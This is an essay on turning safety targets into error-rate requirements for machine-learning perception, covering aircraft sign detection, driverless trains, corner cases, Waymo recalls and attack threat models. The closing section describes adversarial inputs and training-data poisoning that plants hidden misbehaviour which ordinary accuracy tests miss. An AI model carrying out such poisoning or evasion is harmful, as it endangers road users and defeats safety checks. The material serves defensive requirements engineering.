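Before engineers can give a model a share of a safety target, they have to accept that it has a probability of failure. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Pai (2023) reported that the committees writing an aviation standard for machine learning disagreed about whether models have one. A trained model that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same image, so in that sense it is not random. Pai pointed out that EASA accepted failure rates for learned models but not for other software, which looked like a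 contradiction.

Two years later, Pai located the randomness in the inputs. The probability of failure is the total probability of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here 1(x) is 1 if the model's answer to input *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the probability that the model receives that input. The failure probability therefore changes with the mix of inputs, as it did for the cat and dog classifier.

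### From a missed sign to a miss rate per image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives an error limit for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted area. A forward-facing camera films the ground, and a neural network detects No Entry signs in each image. Post-processing confirms a sign once there are enough detections, and a controller then alerts the crew. The full system can also brake automatically, but the paper covers only the alert.

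The example comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The alert backs up pilots, who look out for the signs themselves, so the hazard assessment rates its failure as minor. That rating gives a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Within that target, the fault tree allows the detector to miss signs with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Dmitriev and colleagues assumed a four-hour flight with two No Entry signs and halved the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai keeps this number and states it per taxi operation, but the halving makes more sense if it applies to each sign, because two signs at 2 × 10⁻⁴ each add up to the 4 × 10⁻⁴ allowed per flight.

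The system has only about 1.2 seconds to confirm a sign, during which the network examines 12 images. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, and detection has to begin no more than 85 metres from the sign. The aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot takes to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 m/s². By these figures, about 19 metres remain for detection.

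The post-processing confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more. Let *p* be the probability of a miss in one image. If every image is an independent trial with the same *p*, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of missing the sign altogether is:

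P(missed sign) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to n, with n = 12

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* images are misses. For seven misses there are 792 ways. With *p* = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the remaining terms bring the total to about 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. With *p* = 0.124, the total is about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, which just meets the target.

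Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 and keeps the difference as a margin. In a test, the network has to detect the sign in at least 90% of the images that contain one. This matches the traffic sign team's figure, but here an engineer can trace it to a severity, a fault tree and a confirmation rule, and recalculate it if any of them changes.

One of Pai's other requirements is less clear. It limits the "tolerable miss ratio" in a group of 12 images to 0.187, which is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. If a tester applied this limit to every group, three misses in a group would exceed it. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would miss at least three images in about 11% of groups, even with independent errors, and would fail the test even though Pai's other requirements allow that miss rate.

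### How many images the test needs

A test measures the miss rate in a sample, and the true rate may be higher. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, whatever the distribution of the data:

η ≥ (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2 / δ)

In this formula, η is the number of independent samples, ε the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true rate, and δ the highest acceptable probability of a larger gap. Pai sets δ to 0.001, the same order of magnitude as the safety target, and ε to 0.012, which is half the distance between 0.124 and 0.1, to leave a safety margin. With these values, η is 26,393.

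The halving quadruples the required sample size, which grows with the square of the precision. Without the halving, the formula would require about 6,600 samples. Pai notes that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic and that other methods could require fewer. The usual normal approximation, with the margin kept, gives about 6,800. Both methods still require the samples to be independent.

### Twelve pictures of the same sign

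The 12 images in the detection window are far from independent, because the camera takes them all in little more than a second, of the same sign, in the same light and through the same lens. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. The network has no memory and always gives the same output for the same image, so nearly identical images will tend to produce the same mistake.

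In the extreme case, the network either detects a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. With a miss rate of 0.1, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Milder cases also invalidate the calculation. Suppose the sun blinds the camera completely on 1% of approaches and the network misses about 9% of images on the rest. The average miss rate is still 0.1, as required, but the system misses at least one sign in 100, or 50 times the target. If a sign were completely hidden on just one approach in 5,000, those misses alone would reach the target limit.

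If the failure were major instead of minor, the target would be 100 times stricter, but the miss rate required by the formula would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.06. Halving the errors in single images seems unlikely to make a real warning system 100 times safer, which suggests that the formula relies heavily on the assumption of independence.

Pai acknowledges that the images violate the assumption and gives two replies. First, the requirements meet the target "by construction", because Pai derived them from it, and random behaviour lies between perfect performance and consistent failure. Second, Pai uses the binomial model only to specify the requirements, not to verify them. Testers have to check the component against all the requirements with realistic, correlated images.

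The first reply fails because the derivation guarantees the target only if the errors are independent. The network in the glare example meets the limit of 0.1 but misses the target by a factor of 50.

The second is sound if testers check the top requirement, the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, on complete approaches. Such a test would expose the glare, whatever formula the engineers used earlier. But the safety claim then depends on that test alone, and the limit of 0.1 becomes a development goal, which developers can use to judge roughly how good the network has to be before the expensive test is worth running. A tester who checked only the 0.1 limit would have no evidence that the system meets its target.

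The test on complete approaches may need no more approaches than the test on images. To get 26,393 independent images, testers would need close to 26,393 separate approaches, because further images from the same approach add little. If the system confirmed the sign on all of those approaches, testers could be more than 99% confident that it meets the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. About 15,000 approaches without a miss would give 95% confidence. The approaches would also have to cover airports, weather and times of day in realistic proportions.

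Testers can also look for bad conditions one at a time. Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) did this for a warehouse vehicle in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*. They combined four yes-or-no conditions (a doorway, an obstacle, a person and another vehicle) into 16 situations and gave each a probability of failure. In their example, the probability of failing in the next step was 1% with nothing nearby and 7.6% with another vehicle present. However, their method drops any situation that did not come up in testing, so a rare and dangerous one might get no probability.

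### False alarms

Pai's requirements cover only cases where there is a sign to detect. They assume that the camera works and that nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign. Pai plans to add false detections later and says the current requirements are too optimistic without them.

The omission affects the choice of six detections out of 12 as the threshold. A lower threshold lets the network miss the sign in more images but makes false alarms more likely. The table applies the binomial formula to three thresholds. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of images that contain none.

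| Detections needed to confirm a sign | Highest miss rate per image that meets the target | Probability of a false confirmation in 12 images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 0.17 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 of 12 | 0.12 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 of 12 | 0.08 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A plane encounters two No Entry signs per flight on average, but false alarms can happen at any time. At ten images a second, a ten-minute taxi contains 500 groups of 12 images. With the six-of-twelve rule, this hypothetical network would raise a false alarm on about one taxi in 180. False alarms and missed signs are malfunctions of the same alert in the fault tree, so both have to fit within the target. Pilots who hear too many false alarms may also start to ignore real ones.

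### Errors that persist

Some engineers account for how long errors persist when they derive a requirement. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) studied a car that keeps itself in the middle of its lane at 31 metres a second. The probability of leaving the safe part of the road has to stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derived a requirement that the perception system's estimate of the car's position in the lane may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive frames, or about 1.4 seconds. The probability of breaking this requirement has to stay below 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

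Shahbeigi and colleagues set a limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the probability of errors persisting for all 143 frames. They assumed that errors become more likely as they continue, with a growth factor of 1.05, and calculated that the network may get at most 2.7% of frames wrong, which means an accuracy of at least 97.3%. Assuming independent errors would have given the absurd result that a network could get 86% of frames wrong and still meet the limit.

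The approach is right, but the calculation is shaky. The paper does not give the full formula. Multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% higher than the one before, reproduces its 2.7% error limit, but those probabilities exceed 1 after about 75 frames. The paper then sets the accuracy requirement at 88.9%, which allows four times as many errors as the derived limit. It cites safeguards elsewhere in the system and the results of offline validation, but does not calculate how much either contributes. The requirements for missed and false lane markings, a recall above 91.0% and a precision above 99.5%, are still based on the 2.7% error limit, which a network that only just met the accuracy requirement would exceed.

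Shahbeigi and colleagues include false detections, which Pai leaves for later. They also state that developers cannot use probabilities to handle an error that a particular input triggers every time. Developers must find and remove such errors, and if they find one during validation, they must go back through the safety process.

### A runway system without an error limit

The approach is harder to apply when failure would be catastrophic. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study by General Electric engineers for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examines a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the middle of the runway after touchdown. Each of three cameras sends images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose.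 A flight management system compares the three results and instructs the autopilot.

The hazard assessment rates both the loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, so the system gets DAL A, the strictest level. Paul and colleagues, unlike Pai, do not derive an error limit for the networks. They require each network to calculate the angle but do not specify how accurately, and their example requirements do not mention the distance from the centreline. Another requirement covers the variety of the training data. The main protection against wrong answers is outside the networks. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

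Someone still has to decide how many metres or degrees count as disagreement under this rule and how long a cycle lasts. If a cycle takes a tenth of a second, the aircraft rolls on for one second before the announcement. If it takes a full second, the aircraft rolls on for ten seconds. The three networks could also agree on the same wrong answer. Even when the rule works, it replaces incorrect steering with a loss of steering, which the hazard assessment also rates as catastrophic. A pilot could take over, but the study also considers a version with nobody to do so.

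The network came from earlier research and had been trained on 179,327 simulated images of one runway. In testing, its error, a combined average of the squared errors in distance and angle, was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night. Without a limit on this error, nobody can say whether the night result is acceptable or whether the ODD should exclude night landings. The test set contained 26,396 images, almost exactly the number in Pai's calculation, but they all showed the same runway, so they amount to far fewer independent samples.

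Paul and colleagues list the failure probability of AI models among the open questions. They are right to leave it open at this severity, because showing with 95% confidence that a model meets a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours of direct testing without a failure.

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis with the manufacturer Leonardo, instead sets limits by severity class for a network that predicts a helicopter's change of position over the next ten seconds. An output fails if its error exceeds a fixed tolerance, derived from the accuracy that navigation rules require during an approach. At most 10% of outputs may fail if the consequences are minor, 5% if they are major and 1% if they are catastrophic. Dalla Corte lowers these limits by a margin to allow for differences between test and reality.

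The tolerance has a sound basis, but the percentages do not come from the safety targets. Dalla Corte chose them as ambitious but achievable, and intends them to be used with monitoring and other safeguards. A major hardware failure in the same system has a limit of 10⁻⁵. If the network made five predictions a second, a 5% failure rate would mean 900 bad predictions an hour. Dalla Corte gives formulas for converting the failure share into a probability per flight hour, but leaves them out of the proposed process because the formulas assume that errors are independent.

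### The train that could not see far enough

For a driverless train, the first number to settle is a distance. The German project safe.trAIn, which ran from 2022 to March 2025, worked on a regional train that would detect obstacles on open track. Its detection system needed a range of 600 metres. Trains take a long way to stop, and the distance grows with the square of the speed:

d = v² / 2a

At 120 km/h and with braking of 1 m/s², for example, a train needs about 556 metres, before allowing any time for detection.

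TÜV NORD, the inspection company that assessed the project's safety case, states in its final report, *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, that the system did not reach 600 metres. Better accuracy at shorter range cannot compensate for this, because a train that detects an obstacle too late will hit it however certain the detection is. The operator can reduce the speed instead. With a range of 300 metres and the same brakes, the train in the example could travel at no more than about 88 km/h. That would narrow the ODD and might make the service useless on a main line.

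The project still gave its partners a system to try their methods on. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes one of these methods for a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. Engineers take a known weakness of AI, explain why it matters for this network, break it down into goals and then into verifiable requirements, and choose measures to provide the evidence. The resulting requirements cover more than a single error rate would, but each still needs a justified limit. TÜV NORD found the approach suitable in principle but said the partners had to apply it more thoroughly, above all in proving that their measures worked as well as they claimed. It judged the safety evidence less mature than is normal for conventional software.

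*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight* (2023) estimates a hazard rate directly for freight trains with no staff on board. It uses a fault tree and statistical tests of the networks, and finds the rate acceptable under its stated assumptions. One assumption is that the redundant detection channels fail independently, which raises the same problem of independence as Pai's successive images.

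The number can also come from the performance of human drivers. European rules allow a simpler safety approval if a technical system has similar functions and interfaces to the driver it replaces, but few measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles had been published. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) therefore provides 711 measurements from controlled experiments, which recorded drivers' reaction times and their distance from the obstacle at different speeds and with obstacles of different sizes and contrasts. A requirement based on these data could be that the system detect a given obstacle from at least as far away as most drivers do. It would not establish that drivers are safe enough, and it would cover only the part of their work that the experiments measured.

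A later German project, AutomatedTrain, avoids most of the problem. It concentrates on driverless trips to and from sidings. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents* describes a system that reacts the same way to every object on the track and has no safety-relevant functions based on AI. Nobody therefore needs to derive an error rate for telling a person from a plastic bag, but the train will also stop for harmless objects such as the bag.

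## Turning corner cases into requirements

An error limit derived from a hazard analysis usually applies to the average over many inputs. But some accidents start with inputs that barely affect that average, such as a sign half covered in snow or a person stepping out from behind a trailer. Before testing, engineers try to find these corner cases, which can be rare inputs or unusual combinations of ordinary conditions, and decide what to require for each. Inputs created by an attacker also need a threat model.

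### Five levels

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts the corner cases for a car's cameras into five levels. It describes its examples much like instructions for staging a scene, so that other teams can record them.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | All or part of the image | The car turns west and the setting sun blinds the camera |
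| Domain | The general surroundings | A car from continental Europe drives in Great Britain, where traffic keeps left |
| Object | A thing the model does not know | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | The place or number of familiar things | A storm has blown a tree onto the road |
| Scenario | A sequence of events | A person hidden by a parked construction trailer steps into the road |

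The order, from pixel (easiest) to scenario (hardest), reflects how hard each kind of case is to detect in theory, not how dangerous it is. The scenario level includes joining a motorway for the first time, which Breitenstein and colleagues class as harmless, while a blinded camera can hide a pedestrian. The levels are useful as a checklist, but the severity of each case has to come from the hazard analysis.

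*One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) splits pixel-level corner cases into hardware faults, such as a dead pixel, and physical effects, such as dirt on the lens. This helps with writing requirements because the two need different remedies, such as a repair for a dead pixel and a wiper for a dirty lens.

Whether an input is a corner case can also depend on the model. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) points out that a familiar object in an odd place causes no difficulty for a model that ignores location. Engineers therefore have to review their list of corner cases whenever they replace the model.

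The same paper separates cases in which the camera cannot see what matters. A driver slows down beside parked cars because a child might be behind one, and better image recognition doesn't remove that need. Speed matters even when the system reacts. In January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo hit a student on foot in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and the student reported minor injuries. At that speed, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs almost five metres to stop, even with no reaction time. If a pedestrian may appear closer than that, the requirement has to limit the car's speed.

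### Rare things and ordinary conditions in combination

Some corner cases are single rare events, such as a bear in the street, while others are rare combinations of common conditions. A model that copes with rain, darkness and a dirty windscreen separately may fail when they coincide. If these conditions affect 10%, 20% and 5% of driving time and occur independently, all three coincide 0.1% of the time. A random test set of 2,580 images, the size of the one in the traffic sign audit, would contain two or three examples.

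Some conditions are rare in a dataset but common in operation. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 nine-second driving scenarios collected over two years. Because 88% of them took place in daylight, the paper counts night driving as a rare case. A carmaker could hardly treat night driving as rare when writing requirements.

The distinction affects how engineers search for corner cases. They can list combinations systematically because the ODD description already contains the elements to combine. Such a list would not include the bear unless someone had thought of animals.

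### Finding cases before the test

Expert analysis can start before the system exists. Experts go through the levels and the ODD and ask what could go wrong. They can think of events that nobody has recorded, but the result depends on their experience and imagination.

A grid can list every combination of conditions. Proma and colleagues' four yes-or-no conditions gave 16 situations, but ten would give 1,024. Six well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values from those ten conditions, though they may still miss a failure that occurs only when rain, darkness and dirt are all present. Wiesbrock also objects that tests chosen this way ignore how often each combination occurs, so they can find failures but can't provide an error rate.

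Incident records contain events that experts may have overlooked. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) started from 2,295 crash reports held by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. They dropped 384 with redacted descriptions, then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements. This left 235. A language model rewrote the descriptions as simulated scenarios, and the team selected 20 varied ones because they could run only a limited number of tests. The scenarios exposed failures in a simple driving policy, but the method discarded about 90% of the records. The language model could also change details that did not suit the simulator, so a scenario may differ from the crash it was based on.

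Fleet data, the recordings from cars in use, also contain near misses and oddities that never led to a report, but these are hard to find. *nuReasoning* (2026) scores driving clips from 1 to 10 for rarity and value, using a language model that can interpret images. A clip counts as valuable only if something unusual clearly changed the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake or swerve. This rule works well when a skilled human is driving, but if the car drives itself, the rule misses cases in which the car should have reacted and did not.

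Automatic searches of driving logs are still unreliable. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that searches logs for scenarios matching a description. The system scored 77.21 out of 100 for identifying the right moments, where guessing would score about 50. It scored 36.38 on a stricter measure that also required it to track the right objects.

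### Searching for collisions in simulation

A simulator lets engineers create dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, but choosing those situations at random soon becomes unproductive. In a comparison in *SafePlanner* (2026), random testing found no new faults after three hours, while a guided search kept finding them throughout the seven-hour trial.

Many guided searches use a genetic algorithm, which simulates a set of scenarios, keeps those that score best, mixes and alters them, and repeats. If the score measures how close the cars come to a collision, the search tends to keep producing the same kind of crash.

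Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *From Conflicts to Collisions* by splitting the search into two stages. They tested Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Each scenario specified the speed and manoeuvre of every other vehicle, second by second. In the first stage, the algorithm looked for conflicts, which occur when two vehicles reach the same place within a short time of each other. It kept the scenarios with the most conflicts and created more by slightly changing other vehicles' speeds so that they reached a shared spot at about the same time as the test car. In the second stage, it further altered the scenario with the most conflicts to turn those conflicts into collisions.

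On a straight road, the method found up to 12 types of collision in a single run, compared with 6 for an older tool, AV-Fuzzer, and 10 for another, MOSAT. Without the restriction to straight roads, it found 14, compared with 11 for a third tool, Legend. The method doubled only AV-Fuzzer's count, although Chen and colleagues describe the results as double the diversity of the best existing methods.

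The search varied only the behaviour of other vehicles, so it could not have found a problem with low sun or a bear. It also does not show how often the collisions would happen on a real road, and some may involve driving that nobody would attempt. *Dynasto* (2026) addresses this by checking that the opposing vehicle behaves plausibly, and reports over 22% more failure patterns than the methods it was compared with.

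### Four possible decisions

Engineers can require the model to handle a corner case, exclude it from the ODD, handle it in another part of the system, or accept the remaining risk and give reasons. The following requirements are invented examples.

| Decision | Case | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Require the model to handle it | Pedestrians with crutches or walking frames | In daylight and within 50 metres, the detector shall miss no more than one such pedestrian in 1,000. |
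| Exclude it from the ODD | Floods on fast roads | The car shall not use a road with a speed limit of 40 mph or more while a flood warning covers any part of it. |
| Handle it outside the model | Low sun | If sunlight overexposes more than a fifth of the camera image for half a second, the speed controller shall slow the car to 30 km/h within five seconds. |
| Accept the risk | Small animals | The detector need not recognise animals lighter than 5 kg, because emergency braking would endanger people more than the impact would. The safety team shall review this decision yearly against collision records. |

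It makes sense for the model to handle pedestrians with crutches, because they are part of normal traffic and developers can collect images of them. But if low sun leaves an image with no usable information, training cannot recover it.

The quickest remedy for a corner case is often to exclude it from the system's operating conditions. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected the water, slowed down and drove on. On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of such floods. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

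An exclusion can also be temporary. NHTSA reports in another recall that Waymo's software could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed software to detect and avoid such zones. Exclusions make the service less useful, and they work only if someone can recognise the excluded condition in time.

An accepted risk uses up part of the failure rate that the safety target allows. In Pai's example of the taxiing aircraft, the system could miss no more than one sign in 5,000. If engineers accepted a kind of glare that hides one sign in 20,000, it would use up a quarter of that allowance, and all other causes combined would have to stay within the remaining three quarters.

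### Why each case needs its own limit

A detector can meet an average accuracy requirement while failing completely on a rare group. Suppose one pedestrian in 2,000 uses crutches or a walking frame. Missing all of them would lower a detector's accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, so it could still meet a 99% requirement. A random test with 10,000 pedestrians would include about five from this group. Even if the detector found all five, its true miss rate for the group could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

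That figure comes from a calculation that applies to any test without failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate is probably below 1%. To support a requirement of at most one miss in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a miss, or about 4,700 in total if they see one miss.

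Finding 3,000 such pedestrians by random sampling would mean sampling about six million, so testers have to look for them deliberately. The resulting test set has the wrong proportions for measuring overall accuracy, but testers can correct this by weighting each group's result by its real frequency, as Wiesbrock recommends.

The trials must be independent, as with Pai's images, so 3,000 images of ten people with crutches would not be enough. The formula does not work for a simulation search either, because the algorithm selects scenarios that look dangerous, and many of them are nearly identical.

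### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single accuracy figure can leave out about a language model's performance. The test has 544 questions, 316 of them with images, on simple tasks such as counting objects or following an arrow. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, which differ in details such as a name, a colour or the layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

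The usual accuracy figure is the probability that a single try is correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the probability that a model answers each of the four variants correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. The last column below shows what the stricter score would be if every try had the same, independent chance of success.

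| Model | Single try correct | All 16 tries correct | All 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The real scores are higher than they would be if errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in particular questions. About half of the shortfall on the stricter measure comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Retrying these rarely helps. When Kelly and colleagues gave GPT-6.2 Astra four tries and counted any correct answer, its score rose only from 97.8% to 97.9%.

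These difficult questions often appear among easy ones. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one troublesome question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The 18 models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but failed only 11 times on the other three variants combined. A tester who tried only one of those three would probably have concluded that the models could do the task.

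The scores do not estimate error rates in everyday use, because the team kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development. "Easy" is also relative, since people who answered the original version of each question without tools were right 90.8% of the time. But the same effect would matter for any corner case. A requirement can address it by specifying several variants of each case and, if the model's answers vary between tries, how many times it must succeed on each.

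Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to reduce them. When the team reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on the stricter measure fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3.1 points on vision tasks. Developers who find a corner case in a model's vision therefore cannot count on longer reasoning to fix it.

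### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove past them. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, one car reportedly went around the front of a bus as children were getting off.

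NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as obstructing the bus and drove on. The harm came from combining the new predictions with an existing feature and an ordinary school bus.

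The first known case happened on 22 September, and Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, noted in an email to Waymo that schools in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents and wanted the cars off the road during student pickup and drop-off. This restriction would have excluded the case from the ODD. Waymo declined the request, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*.

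A limit on the average citation rate would not have revealed the problem. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so 12 citations over seven weeks comes to roughly one per 1.2 million miles.

A tailored requirement might have been: "On an undivided road, in either direction, the car shall stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and shall remain stationary until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. No rule about obstructing other vehicles shall override this." Without the words "remain stationary until", a test could end as soon as the car stopped, and the faulty software would have passed. Because the fault appeared with an update, the requirement should also specify that testers repeat the test for every release. Each time, they would need about 3,000 varied encounters without a failure to show that the car fails in fewer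 than one in 1,000.

Even this would not have covered a later incident. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, on a dry road in clear daylight. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The engineers had moved a difficult decision from the model to a person, who got it wrong. A further requirement could be that the car must not proceed on one remote answer alone while its own cameras still show a possible stop signal.

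In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 update had fixed the defect. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). To turn the absence of citations into an upper bound on the failure rate, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had encountered since then, and whether anyone would have noticed each violation.

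## Turning threats into requirements

The error rates in the earlier examples assume that inputs appear at their natural frequencies. An attacker can break this assumption by finding an input that the model gets wrong and putting it in front of the camera. This raises the input's probability in Pai's formula to almost 1, however rare it is in ordinary traffic. A classifier that fails on one image in a million would do very well in a hazard analysis, but an attacker could still make it fail by printing that image on a poster.

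Security engineers therefore start from a threat model, which describes the likely attackers. They estimate how much effort an attack would take and how much harm it could do, whereas a hazard analysis estimates how often something happens.

### Rating an attack

For road vehicles, the standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) summarises the steps. Analysts list the assets worth protecting, such as sensor data or a cryptographic key. They describe the damage that compromising each asset could cause, and rate it from negligible to severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They then trace the attack paths, the sequences of actions that could cause the damage, and rate the feasibility of each from very low to high. The damage and feasibility ratings together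 give a risk value from 1 to 5. The manufacturer can avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

An attacker's access depends on who they are. Breier and Hou distinguish the car's owner, a workshop, a stranger with minutes or hours near the car, an analyst who buys a spare part and studies it in a laboratory, and a remote attacker who can run code on the car. The owner is easy to overlook because people seldom attack their own property, but an owner who disables a speed limiter endangers other people on the road.

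The standard gives three example methods for rating the feasibility of an attack. The simplest is based only on the type of access, so an attack over a network rates high and one that needs physical access rates very low. Breier and Hou show that two of the three methods always rate physical attacks very low, however weak the protection. A team that counted a sticker on a road sign as physical access would dismiss the attack without examining the classifier.

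The third method adds up points for five kinds of effort. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table applies the method to a hypothetical attack that uses a printed poster, first for the team that develops the attack and then for someone who copies it after publication.

| Kind of effort | First team | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months (17) | Up to a week (1) |
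| Expertise | Expert (6) | Proficient (3) |
| Knowledge of the product | Public (0) | Public (0) |
| Window of opportunity | Easy (1) | Easy (1) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Standard (0) |
| Total | 24, low | 5, high |

Both columns describe the same car. Breier and Hou recommend rating for the follower, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and attack procedures spread in that time. The total also doesn't show what kind of effort an attack takes. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured attacks on machine learning models for autonomous vehicles and concluded that no single value represents the attacker's effort, so they use four values and interpret each separately.

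### Four attacks and their settings

A taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by life-cycle stage and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The same attack can be easy in one product and close to impossible in another.

Manipulated inputs, also called evasion attacks or adversarial examples, are inputs that someone has altered to make the model give a wrong answer. The attacker needs a way to get them to the sensor. Anyone can put a poster beside a road, but few people can alter a camera image inside the car. The digital attack that cut the traffic sign classifier's accuracy to 21% requires that second kind of access. When Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten uses of AI in vehicles, they considered the attacker's access, whether an attack scales and whether anyone has demonstrated it. They rated attacks on traffic sign assistants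 and lane keeping as simple, and attacks on adaptive cruise control as complex.

An attacker can poison training data by adding or altering examples so that the model later misbehaves. Alina Oprea, co-author of a NIST publication on such attacks, says in GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* that controlling a few dozen training samples can be enough. An attacker could realistically do this if developers collect images from the public web or accept them from users. If a carmaker records all its data with its own vehicles, the attacker would probably need an accomplice at the company or its labelling contractor. An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the poisoning, because the model can behave normally except in the situation the attacker chose. A requirement against poisoning therefore has to cover where the data comes from.

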